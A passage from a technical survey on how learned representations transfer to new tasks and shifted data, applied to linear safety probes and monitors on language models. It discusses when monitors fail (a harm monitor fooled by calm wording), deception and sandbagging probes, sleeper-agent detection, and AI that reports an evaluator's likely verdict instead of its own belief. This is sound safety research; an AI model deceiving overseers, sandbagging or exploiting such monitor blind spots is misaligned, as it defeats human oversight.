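*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) reports that linear probes for tasks left out of training generally improved as small transformers were trained on more tasks. However, when the models were fine-tuned on a few examples of a new task, transfer worked best if training had included a directly related task, so having many source tasks does not make up for lacking a relevant one.

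### Simple source heads and a complex target head

*Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions* (Xu and Tewari, 2021) lets the source and target heads come from different predictor classes. Its definition of diversity has the same form as before, except that the source loss allows only heads from the source class and the target loss only heads from the target class. Xu and Tewari multiply by ν rather than divide by it, so a larger ν is worse in their paper.

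Their positive result concerns target heads more complex than the source heads. If the source tasks are diverse for heads of their own class, they are also diverse for target heads that apply a further function to the outputs of several source-class heads, as long as that function is not too steep. A neural network with extra layers has this structure.

When the source heads are linear, the reason is that linear heads able to reproduce every linear function of the true features from the learned representation can also reproduce the features themselves. A deep target head can reproduce the features in its first layer and then compute whatever it needs from them. "Not too steep" means that the output changes by at most L times the change in the input. With squared error, the factor in the bound should be L² rather than the L that Xu and Tewari give, which weakens the guarantee for steep functions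 but doesn't change the conclusion. Shimizu proves a similar result for features from pretrained networks.

Source regressions and a target classifier can use the same class of predictors, such as linear scores, which the classifier turns into probabilities with a logistic function. The loss does change, but Xu and Tewari show that diversity under squared error carries over to losses whose curvature stays within suitable limits. A logistic target meets this requirement because its excess loss is at most one eighth of the squared error in the score. Starting from a source classifier is harder. Where the correct probability is 0.99, a small error in the score adds about 1/25 as much excess loss as where it is 0.5. A source task with only clear-cut cases therefore gives weak information about the features behind the score.

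### Complex source heads and a simple target head

Xu and Tewari point out that transfer is lossless only if every representation that is optimal for the sources is also optimal for the target. A more flexible target head makes this condition easier to meet, because it can work with more representations. A more flexible source head makes it harder to meet, because it can fit the sources with more representations, including some that the target head cannot use.

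Shimizu gives a small example. Let X be uniform between −1 and 1, and let both the source and the target answer be |X|. The representation R(X) = |X| suits both. Now allow the source head to be a small network with two ReLU units, where ReLU(a) is a if a is positive and zero otherwise. The representation R′(X) = X + 1 then fits the source perfectly as well, because

|X| = ReLU(R′ − 1) + ReLU(1 − R′).

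A linear target head cannot do this. Its best prediction from X + 1 is the constant 1/2, with a squared error of 1/12. Transfer fails even though the source and target have the same inputs and answers and R′ contains more information than R. If the source head had been linear, X + 1 would not have fitted the source, and training would have had to find a representation that a linear head can use.

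A network's random starting values may affect which of several equally good representations it learns. Shimizu uses this to build a test for economists who take features from pretrained networks and do not have the source data. The test compares the final estimate across networks that differ only in their random seed, and significant disagreement is evidence against transfer. Agreement is weaker evidence for transfer, since every network could have dropped the same feature.

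Nonlinear source heads can also greatly increase the number of tasks needed. Suppose the representation has 20 features, each either 1 or −1, and consider heads of the form

f(u) = ReLU(w·u − 19),

where the 20 weights in w are also 1 or −1. If u matches w exactly, then w·u = 20 and the output is 1. Otherwise w·u is at most 18 and the output is 0. Each head therefore detects just one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible patterns. A thousand source tasks cover at most a thousand patterns, and a representation can merge all the others without any loss on the sources. A target head that detects one of the merged patterns then fails. With linear heads, 20 independent source tasks would have determined all 20 features.

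Xu and Tewari prove more generally that, for ReLU heads that respond only in a narrow region, the number of source tasks needed for diversity grows exponentially with the number of features. The source and target heads in this theorem belong to the same class, so the failure comes from the nonlinear source heads and not from a mismatch between classes. Other sets of nonlinear tasks may be more informative, since a head that responds over a broad region may respond to many patterns at once.

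They also give a lower bound for other classes. It depends on how many heads must each give the same output for two representation values before every other head must do so too. While the number of source tasks, t, is below this threshold (a version of the eluder dimension from learning theory), some target can have at least t/2 times the sources' average extra loss.

In simulations with very small networks, nonlinear source heads gave no significant improvement over training on the target alone, and heads with two or three layers seemed to make performance worse. Increasing the number of source outputs while keeping the total number of observations fixed reduced the target error. The networks had only four units per layer by default, so these results illustrate the theory but provide little evidence about large models.

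Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, found a similar effect in a two-layer transformer trained to divide numbers modulo 97, with a multi-layer head in place of the usual linear output layer. The head reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. In some training runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circular pattern that makes the arithmetic easier, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs. A network with a nonlinear head can therefore learn a linearly readable representation even though the head doesn't require one.

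### Usable information

In both Shimizu's example and the transformer, the representation contains the answer but a linear head cannot extract it. Conditional independence, the definition of sufficiency used so far, ignores this difference because it places no limit on the head. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that takes the limit into account. For a predictor class V, the usable information in R about Y is

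I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R).

H_V(Y | R) is the smallest average log loss that a predictor in V can achieve when given R, and H_V(Y) is the smallest achievable without R. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to the correct answer. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits.

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. For linear regression with normal errors of fixed variance, usable information is proportional to R², the share of variance explained. Usable information can be much lower than mutual information. For example, an encrypted message has as much mutual information with its subject as the plain text does, but a reader who can't decrypt it can use almost none of that information. Decrypting the message makes the information usable without increasing the mutual information.

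*Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) defines sufficiency relative to a class of predictors, V. A representation is V-sufficient if no other representation has more V-usable information about the answer. Equivalently, some predictor in V can use it to achieve the lowest loss that V can achieve with any representation. A one-to-one recoding of the features always preserves ordinary sufficiency, but it can destroy V-sufficiency, for example by mixing features that a linear predictor could previously separate.

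The exclusive-or of two bits is the standard small example. Let B₁ and B₂ be independent fair coin flips, coded as 0 or 1, and let Y be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The pair (B₁, B₂) is sufficient because it determines Y. A linear head computes a score s = w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + b and converts it to a probability. Any such score satisfies

s(0, 1) + s(1, 0) = s(0, 0) + s(1, 1).

The two cases with Y = 1 therefore have the same average score as the two cases with Y = 0. Because log loss is convex, the head minimizes its loss by giving every case a probability of 50%. Its loss is then 1 bit, the same as without the input, so the linearly usable information is 0 bits.

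A head that also receives the product B₁B₂ can use the score

s = w(B₁ + B₂ − 2B₁B₂ − ½),

which is w/2 when Y = 1 and −w/2 when Y = 0. The loss approaches zero as w grows, so this class can extract the full 1 bit. If a later layer of a network computes the product and stores it as a feature, a linear head can extract the bit from that layer, even though the layer contains no new information about Y.

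The result here depends on the measure. A linear threshold can classify three of the four combinations correctly, for an accuracy of 75%, even though its usable information is zero and the AUROC of any linear score is exactly 0.5.

A lie detector could run into the same problem. Suppose a model's activations contain one feature for whether the model represents a claim as true and another for whether it is about to assert or deny the claim. A lie is a mismatch between the two, so detecting one means computing an exclusive-or. A linear probe that receives only these two features cannot separate lies from honest answers, even if each feature is perfectly readable on its own. A linear threshold can, however, detect that a file is confidential and its recipient is outside the company, because it only has to flag cases in which both features are present.

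Meng and colleagues separate failing to recover features from failing to combine them. For a task with one input, let e be the error rate of a readout that recovers the relevant features. The best allowed head's error on the task is then within e of its error in imitating the ideal rule applied to the readout. With exclusive-or, both bits are perfectly recoverable, so e is zero and better recovery would not help, but a linear classifier still gets 25% of the cases wrong.

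They also show that a head needs consistent coordinates. When they applied reversible changes of coordinates that differed from one input to the next, the score on new tasks fell from 0.41 to 0.02. Undoing the changes restored it to 0.41. An unrestricted head can compensate for a reversible change that is the same for every input, but in general no single head can compensate for changes that vary between inputs if it can't tell which change was applied.

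### A simple monitor on a complex model

A linear probe on a language model is a simple target head on a representation that the developer trained for another purpose. The theory is most favourable at the last hidden layer, where the model's own head is the linear map that scores the next token, at least for features that matter to those scores. At a middle layer, the model's head consists of all the remaining layers, which are highly nonlinear, so no theorem guarantees that a linear probe can read what those layers use. Shimizu recommends the last hidden layer for this reason, although it may lack information that an earlier layer still had.

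Saurez and colleagues argue that linear probes work because transformers pass information through linear maps, so any feature read through such a map must lie along the same directions in every context. Their theorem applies only to features they define as linearly readable, so its conclusion is nearly true by definition. The theorem explains why the output layer favours linear structure, but it does not establish that a safety-relevant property has that structure, particularly if later layers use the property only in combination with something else.

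If a linear probe fails, the information may be absent or in a form the probe can't use. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used activations from before a model starts answering to predict whether its answer would be correct. For GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning effort, a multi-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a linear probe. Under standard decoding, multi-layer probes gave little or no improvement. They were also worse than linear probes at predicting the exact success rate when reasoning effort was high. A nonlinear form can therefore explain only part of the loss.

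More flexible probes also need more data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared probes in 72 settings with 300 cases each. The median multi-layer probe scored 0.015 lower in AUROC than the matching linear probe, and another nonlinear method scored 0.068 lower. The multi-layer probe beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 in only four settings. At this sample size, the extra variance usually lowered AUROC more than fitting nonlinear structure raised it. A developer with few examples of misuse may do better with a linear probe even if the property is partly nonlinear.

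A flexible probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examined 72 model-task pairs in which steering can make the model perform the task. The model's own output layer, applied to the intermediate activations, could read the answer in 61 pairs. One more needed a small correction to that readout, and five needed a multi-layer probe. In the last five, no readout worked, although steering succeeded 46% to 90% of the time. On a task about the colours of objects, the multi-layer probe had the right answer among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time. But it scored 88% to 99% on a control, so its success was not evidence that the model represented the answer.

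Developers can also adapt the representation to the monitor. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) studies robot models whose heads turn images and instructions into actions. Further training with one kind of head can fit the representation so closely to that head that other kinds become difficult to train. Training with several kinds reduced this problem, and improved results by 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points when the final head was one of the kinds used in training. Developers could similarly include linear safety heads among the source tasks, but this would cover only properties they already had labels for.

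## Inputs that the source data did not cover

The fifth premise of the argument is that a predictor keeps working on inputs that the sources did not cover. Federici and colleagues explain why training data alone cannot support this premise. If an input has zero probability in the training data, those data don't define a distribution of answers for it. Any guarantee has to come from assumptions about the predictor or the world.

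### Two features that always coincide

In the monitor's source data, real harm (r1) and alarming wording (r2) always occur together, so r1 = r2 in every case. If the monitor is linear, with score w₁r1 + w₂r2, its score on these data equals (w₁ + w₂)r1, and the data constrain only the sum of the weights. More cases of the same kind would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would give no information about the difference between the weights.

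In this example, the monitor weights both features equally, so its score is r1 + r2. Source cases score 0 or 2, so any threshold between those values separates them perfectly. The invented deployment set below leaves out harm spread over tool actions, and r1 and r2 disagree on 30% of its cases.

| Kind of interaction | r1 | r2 | Cases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 350 | 0 |
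| Harmful, alarming wording | 1 | 1 | 350 | 2 |
| Harmful, calm wording | 1 | 0 | 150 | 1 |
| Benign, alarming wording | 0 | 1 | 150 | 1 |

The monitor gives all 300 disagreements the same score. With a threshold below 1 it raises 150 false alarms, and with a threshold above 1 it misses 150 harmful requests. Its accuracy is 85% either way, compared with 100% for a monitor that reads only r1 and 70% for one that reads only r2. Its AUROC is a high 0.955, even though it cannot tell a calm harmful request from an alarming benign one.

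If the provider's policy had been to flag alarming wording, the source labels would have been the same, but the r1 and r2 monitors would have swapped error rates. Equal weighting gives an error rate of 15% under both policies. Every monitor's error rates under the two policies add up to 30%, so weighting the features equally evens out the error between the policies without lowering the average.

The training procedure determines the weights. Many procedures favour the smallest weights that fit the data, and these are equal if both features take the values 0 and 1. But suppose a network encodes wording twice as strongly, so that r2 takes the values 0 and 2. The smallest weights are then in the ratio 1 to 2, and wording adds four times as much to the score as harm does. With a threshold halfway between the two source scores, the monitor follows wording whenever the two features disagree, and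 gets 30% of the cases wrong. The strength of the encoding therefore determines which feature the monitor follows, although it has nothing to do with which feature is right. One correctly labelled case where the features disagree would be enough to choose between the two rules.

### When every source-optimal head works

Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, work out which representations avoid this problem. In their setup, a developer fixes a representation R and fits a head to unlimited data from one source. Several heads may be equally good on that source, and Ruan et al. judge R by whichever of these heads does worst on the target.

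The theorem makes two main assumptions. The best prediction for an input must be the same in every domain where the input occurs, which is a slightly weaker form of covariate shift. The same set of best predictions must also occur in every domain. For a classifier judged by accuracy, this means that each label is the right one for some input in each domain. Under these assumptions, every source-optimal head is also optimal on every target if and only if R meets two conditions:

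1. R is discriminative, meaning that some single head on R predicts as well as possible from the full input in all domains.
2. R(X) has the same support in every domain.

The conditions are enough because, if R is discriminative, the best prediction at a given value of R is the same wherever that value occurs. A source-optimal head must make that prediction at every value the source produces, so it is also optimal on the target if the target produces no other values.

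The support condition is also necessary. If the target produces a value of R that the source never does, a head can predict anything at that value without increasing its source loss, so some source-optimal head predicts incorrectly there. Under the assumptions, a suitable representation always exists, because R(X) can be the best prediction for X.

Four representations of the monitor's inputs show how the conditions work. The error rates are for the deployment set above.

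| Representation | Values in source | Values in deployment | Lowest possible error | Error of the worst source-optimal head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0% | 0% |
| r2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 30% | 30% |
| r1 and r2 separately | (0, 0), (1, 1) | all four pairs | 0% | 30% |
| r1 + r2 | 0, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 15% | 15% |

Only r1 meets both conditions. A representation that keeps only the wording has matching support but is not discriminative. One that keeps both features is discriminative but lacks matching support, so keeping more information does not by itself make a head reliable.

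Giving R(X) the same support in every source is much easier than giving it the same distribution, because the frequencies may differ. The base rate can be 50% in one source and 10% in another. In the earlier example with Y = X + noise, where X follows N(0, 1) in one source and N(5, 1) in the other, R(X) = X meets both conditions because both distributions cover the whole line.

That example also shows that the theorem guarantees little for finite samples. Half of the second source's inputs are above 5, but a million cases from the first would contain only 0.3 such inputs on average. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume unlimited source data.

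The paper also places no restriction on the heads, and notes that the support condition could probably be weaker for a restricted predictor class. For example, suppose the source data also contain harmful requests in calm wording, represented by (1, 0). A linear regression then has to fit the scores 0 at (0, 0), 1 at (1, 1) and 1 at (1, 0). The only solution is the score r1, which is correct for benign requests in alarming wording, although the source data contain none. Assuming linearity would give a wrong score for these requests if the correct answer depended on an exclusive-or of the two features.

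### What a developer must know about the target

The theorem identifies good representations but doesn't give a way to find them from source data. In the monitor example, the representation "r1 or r3" would meet both conditions even if the deployment data included harm spread over tool actions (r3), but nothing in the source data favours "r1 or r3" over r1 alone.

Ruan and colleagues prove that this difficulty affects any method that chooses a representation from the source data alone. If its representation beats a constant one on some target outside the source's support, there are infinitely many targets on which it does worse than a constant one. For example, suppose the constant predictor always answers "benign", and the learned head answers "harmful" for some input x that the source never contained. If x makes up 99% of cases in a target and is in fact benign, the head is wrong at least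 99% of the time, and the constant predictor at most 1%. The covariate shift assumption allows this target because the source data don't constrain the answer for x.

The proof counts possible targets without weighting them by likelihood, so it rules out a guarantee of good performance, but performance may still be good in practice. Still, an experiment on PACS, the image dataset with four styles, shows that access to the target matters. Ruan and colleagues paired each representation with a deliberately bad head that fitted the source but learned wrong labels for target images. The average log likelihood on the target, where 0 is perfect, was −0.8 when they trained the representation on labelled images in all four styles, and −4.2 when they left out the target style.

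Ruan and colleagues also prove that paired descriptions of the inputs, such as captions for images, can provide this knowledge in place of labels. This requires that two images with the same possible captions have the same correct answer, and that the same range of captions occur in every domain. Photographs and sketches of a dog come close to this, since people describe both as a dog. The supports of R must still match.

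Ruan and colleagues suggest that this explains the robustness of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. After some fine-tuning, a linear classifier on CLIP's representation reached 94.9% on PACS, compared with 86.7% for ordinary training. It reached only 40.6% on the wildlife photographs in TerraIncognita, compared with 53.0% for ordinary training. They attribute the lower score to a probable lack of such photographs in CLIP's training data. The results fit the theory, but CLIP's data may also have included many paintings and sketches, in which case the PACS styles were not new to it. Ruan and colleagues also used target data to choose the fine-tuning settings.

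### Robust agents and causal models

Other theoretical work starts from robust behaviour and derives what a system must have learned to achieve it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, represent the world as a causal model. The model consists of a graph showing which variables directly affect which others, and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. A shift is an intervention, which changes one or more variables from outside and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. An agent's regret is the difference between its expected utility and the best achievable.

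The earlier flu example shows why the causal direction matters. If every patient in that epidemic, where 10% have flu, took a perfect cough suppressant, nobody would cough, but the probability of flu would still be 10%. A doctor who believed that coughing causes flu would instead use the rate among patients in the original records who didn't cough, which is about 1%. Both causal models fit those records exactly, so more records of the same kind would not help the doctor choose between them.

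The main theorem considers an agent that makes optimal decisions under every local intervention and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the other variables, for example by fixing, shifting or flipping it. For almost all decision tasks that meet the theorem's assumptions, the agent's decisions determine the causal model of everything that affects its utility. If the decisions instead have a small regret δ, they determine an approximate model, which may leave out weak causal links and has errors roughly proportional to δ. Conversely, a good approximate model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

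The proof recovers the model by finding the mixtures of interventions at which the agent changes its decision. For example, suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1, and the agent earns 1 for guessing Y correctly. To find p, the probability that Y = 1 when X is set to 1, an experimenter announces a mixture in which X is set to 1 with probability q and Y is set to 0 otherwise. The probability that Y = 1 is then qp, so an optimal agent guesses 1 only if qp is above one half. If the agent switches its guess at q = 0.625, p must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

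Repeating this with X set to 0 shows whether X affects Y. If X has no effect, the agent switches at the same q. An agent with a regret of up to 0.02 could switch between 0.6125 and 0.6375, which gives estimates of p from 0.78 to 0.82.

### Testing the theorem's premises

The theorem requires low regret under interventions on every variable in the environment, including those the agent can't observe. No benchmark tests close to that many interventions. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts still requires some causal knowledge, but the theorem does not determine how much. Interventions also don't represent every shift naturally. They mention selection bias and changes in the set of variables as exceptions, and giving an agent a new kind of tool may change the set of variables.

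They also assume that the agent knows which intervention has taken place. This does not weaken the main claim, because adapting to an unknown shift is at least as hard as adapting to a known one. The assumption matters for the converse, though, because a monitor with a perfect causal model may still fail if it has no information that attackers have started to use calm wording.

Another premise is that the best decision rule depends on the distribution of the environment. A monitor that always observes r1 doesn't meet this condition, because "flag r1" is the best rule however the wording changes. The monitor is therefore robust without a model of how wording and harm are related. An agent needs causal knowledge when it has to infer something it cannot observe.

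The original proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, such as classification, so it excludes agents that use tools. Richens and Everitt expected that this restriction could be removed. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved a version for agents whose actions change their environment, in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

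The theorem derives a causal model from robustness, though, so it cannot provide the evidence of robustness that a developer needs to trust a system. To apply the theorem, the developer would first have to establish that the system has low regret under a wide range of shifts.

### New goals and new environments

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that pursue many goals in one unchanged environment. Suppose an agent can handle sequences of up to n sub-goals, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine the probability P of each outcome of each action to within

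√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error in the estimated probability of an outcome is at most 0.11 if the true probability is 0.5. If the true probability is 0.001, the limit is 0.007, almost seven times the true value. An agent can therefore be competent at long tasks without having learned how often rare events happen. Many of the outcomes that matter for safety are rare. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need not have learned any of these probabilities.

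Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. An agent that plans in an unchanged environment has to know how its actions lead from one state to the next. It doesn't need to know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, but that matters once someone intervenes on one of them. Good performance on many new tasks is therefore weak evidence of robustness to new conditions.

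### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

Even complete records of an agent's behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do when its environment changes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It has learned the exact effects of both on blood pressure and on the outcome. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Two internal models fit the training data equally well but make different predictions for these patients. The table gives the probability of a good outcome.

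| Situation | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, both models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| With the second drug, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| With the second drug, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with the first model will choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second will choose treatment 0. The models have different implications for patients whose blood pressure would otherwise have been bad, and the training data include no such patient with good blood pressure.

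Bellot and colleagues also derive when an observer can rule out a decision. For a yes-or-no outcome and a shift that sets blood pressure to "good", the observer can rule out treatment 0 only if

P₁(good pressure, good outcome) + P₀(good pressure, bad outcome) > 1,

where P₁ and P₀ are probabilities in the training data under each treatment. Only 40% of the training patients have good blood pressure, so the sum cannot exceed 0.8. If 90% had it, and treatment 1 worked for 90% of them and treatment 0 for 20%, the sum would be 0.81 + 0.72 = 1.53. The observer could then be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0. This is a gradual version of the support condition, since past behaviour is informative about a new situation to the extent that training already covered it.

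### A missing feature or an unused one

A predictor can fail on new inputs because its representation lacks the right feature, or because its head relies on another feature. Federici and colleagues separate these causes by splitting the test error into the information the representation loses and the head's error given that representation. Suppose a head assigns 99% probability to the answer matching r2, and r1 and r2 disagree on 30% of deployment cases. The table gives the error in bits per case.

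| What the representation keeps | Total error | Information lost | Error a new head can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| r2 only | 2.00 | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| r1 and r2 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

Training a new head on cases that separate the features shows which problem each monitor has. Their outputs alone don't show this, because the two monitors behave identically.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) ran the classic experiments in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks normally on data with a shortcut, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on a small set in which the shortcut did not predict the answer. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut is the background, which matches the bird in 95% of the training images. The table gives percentage accuracy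 on average and for the worst combination of answer and shortcut.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | Mention of a social group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

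The networks had learned much more about the right features than their answers suggested. Average accuracy fell because the shortcut helps on data like the training set.

In another test, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on images with a plain grey background, so it could recognise the birds. However, they had started from a network already trained on ImageNet, and the bird features may have come from that earlier training.

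They therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied entirely on the digit, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new linear head could still classify the bottom half when it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably when it showed a photograph of a car or truck. If 1% of the training images broke the pattern, a new head classified the photographs almost as well as a network trained on them alone. Whether a network learns a redundant feature seems to depend on how hard the feature is and on whether the training data contains any exceptions to the pattern.

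Retraining the last layer still requires labelled cases in which the coinciding features disagree, which the small retraining set provides. It also helps less when the network represents the right feature only weakly. An ImageNet network classified 21% of images with conflicting shape and texture by their shape. Retraining its last layer on images without normal textures raised this to 34%, but training the whole network on such images raised it to 81%.

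The guard models that Jiao and Anderson tested in 2026 also represent information that their outputs don't use. Deception probes can fail for either reason too.

Giving a model the right causal structure does not ensure that the model uses it. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models that receive a causal graph estimated from the data with one that receives none, over 1,240 training runs. Among comparable runs, the accuracy of the graph correlated with lower error on shifted data both for the models that received it (up to 0.59) and for the model that did not (0.69), and the difference between the groups was not significant. A likely explanation is that some datasets are easier, which makes both the graph and the predictions more accurate.

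### When nobody can label the disagreements

The causal-model theorem takes the agent's goal as given. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, point out that two goals can coincide throughout training and diverge elsewhere, just as two features can. In their example, engineers train an AI to judge whether code is correct, and every training label is right. The AI could learn to report either whether the code is correct or whether an engineer would call it correct. Both rules fit every training label, but they differ on code with bugs too subtle for an engineer to notice.

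Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce an AI that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of reporting its own belief. This holds if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and if the training procedure does not favor some agents over others among those that perform optimally in training. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally on all distributions predicts the evaluator's verdict.

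The first result shows that a bad outcome is possible, not that it is likely. Real training procedures tend to produce some solutions over others, such as those with small weights or simple rules, but these need not be honest. More knowledge doesn't remove the problem, because an AI with a perfect model of the code and of the engineer can follow either rule.

Last-layer retraining would need labelled examples on which the two rules disagree, which are the cases the engineer gets wrong. Developers can create some by planting subtle bugs in code and recording where they are. However, a head trained on planted bugs may not work on natural ones, since its training data would not include them.

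## Safety probes on new tasks within one model

The same gap between staged and natural cases affects safety probes. Developers train a probe on lies or attacks they can label, then rely on it to detect others. If the model stays fixed, it computes the same representation of a given input whatever the task, but the old head may not work on the new task.

### How a probe is trained

To train a probe, a developer runs labelled texts through the frozen model, records the activations at one layer and fits a small classifier to them. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares the main choices on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probe's direction can come from logistic regression or, like many steering directions, from a difference between mean activations. The model produces one activation vector per token, so the developer also has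 to pool them, for example by taking the last one, averaging them or learning a weighted average. The best choices differed between the three behaviours studied: deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and awareness that the stakes are high.

The choice of tokens the probe reads also matters. Bajwa and Poesio's deception data start from 306 true facts. Each fact, with its last five words removed, appears twice as the assistant's answer, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe reads only the answer, because the instruction contains the label. The answer is identical in both versions, so a classifier given only those words could do no better than chance. But the answer's activations can still carry information from the instruction, so the probe may detect an instruction to deceive rather than an intention to deceive.

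One layer's activations are a natural candidate for a shared representation. Taken over all tokens, they determine everything that the later layers compute, so they must contain, in some form, anything in the input that affects the model's next token. Pooling them into a single vector can lose some of this information. Reusing a probe requires the two tasks to share a direction as well as a representation, because the developer keeps the old head, whereas Ge and colleagues fit a new one to labelled target cases.

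Safety probes sometimes work on tasks they were not trained on. Anthropic tested probes on sleeper agents, which are models that researchers trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The probes were trained on generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with yes and with no. They worked well across several triggers, training methods and kinds of misbehaviour. The activations of these models had a prominent linear feature for whether a prompt would set off the misbehaviour. Anthropic left open whether naturally arising deception would be as easy to detect.

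### A deception probe on three new tasks

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, study a case in which transfer is uneven. They use four datasets from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. In the source task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct plays a character with an opportunity to lie. After the removal of ambiguous answers, 172 deceptive and 59 honest ones remain. The three target tasks are:

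- Insider Trading Report, in which the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information.
- Insider Trading Confirm, in which the model has already hidden this and someone asks it to confirm that it used none.
- Sandbagging, in which the model has instructions to underperform deliberately on some tasks.

Yoo and Skapars average the layer-15 activations over each answer and fit a logistic regression to the source data. This probe has an AUROC of 0.874 on Insider Trading Confirm, 0.706 on Insider Trading Report and 0.606 on Sandbagging.

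To find out why the source probe fails on the targets, they compute the principal components of the source activations. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Probes trained on labelled target data using only the first 100 components have AUROCs between 0.869 and 0.950 on the three targets. Those components therefore contain the information needed to detect deception, and the source probe fails because it gives them the wrong weights.

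Yoo and Skapars then look for components on which a source-trained probe does transfer. Their search starts with no components and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the AUROC on the target. This requires target labels, so a developer without them couldn't run the search. The labels determine only which components the probe may use, and the source data still determine its weights. The search selects an average of 15 components for Insider Trading Report, 8 for Insider Trading Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars treat the resulting probe's performance on target cases held out of the search as an upper bound on transfer.

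The last method needs no target data. For each component, the language model GPT-5-mini receives the eight source examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. It describes how the two groups differ and rates from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception in other settings. No component scores above 6, and 19 score 6 in two separate runs. The middle row shows the results for a probe restricted to these 19.

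| Components available to the source-trained probe | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen using target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

Selection by description closes 78% of the gap between the first and last rows on Insider Trading Report, but only 25% on Sandbagging. The first figure is (0.881 − 0.706)/(0.929 − 0.706) = 0.78. Insider Trading Confirm does little to distinguish the methods, because most do about equally well on it.

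The descriptions help explain the choices. One component that scored 6 contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, which could matter in many kinds of lie. Another that scored 3 contrasts talk of medical leave with talk of project status. But the search with target labels chose the second component for two of the three tasks, so a component's description doesn't always show how useful it will be.

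### Present but not identified

A small example shows how a probe can miss information that is present. Suppose two independent components each have variance 1 within each class. The first measures evasiveness, and its average is 2 higher for deceptive answers in both the source and the target. The second measures a habit of wording in the source scenarios, and its average is 4 higher for deceptive answers in the source but the same for both classes in the target.

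With unlimited data, logistic regression weights the components in proportion to these differences, so wording gets twice the weight of evasiveness. The resulting probe has an AUROC of 0.999 on the source but only 0.74 on the target. A probe that used only evasiveness would score 0.92 on both. If deceptive answers in the target scored 1 lower than honest ones on the wording component, on average, the first probe would be no better than chance.

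As with coloured MNIST, a developer who used only source data would make the wrong choice. The developer needs target labels, or a judgement about what deception generally involves, to identify evasiveness as the component to trust.

Two simpler rules for choosing components failed in Yoo and Skapars's tests. Components with large weights in the source probe transferred about as well as the full activations. Components with large weights in a target-trained probe worked well on Insider Trading Report but scored below chance on Sandbagging, probably because some components separate honest from deceptive answers in opposite directions in the source and target tasks, so training on source data gives them the wrong sign.

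These results come from one model, one layer and one small source dataset. Yoo and Skapars didn't remove the chosen components while the model was running, so we don't know whether the model uses them when it deceives.

### Comparing probes with text-only classifiers

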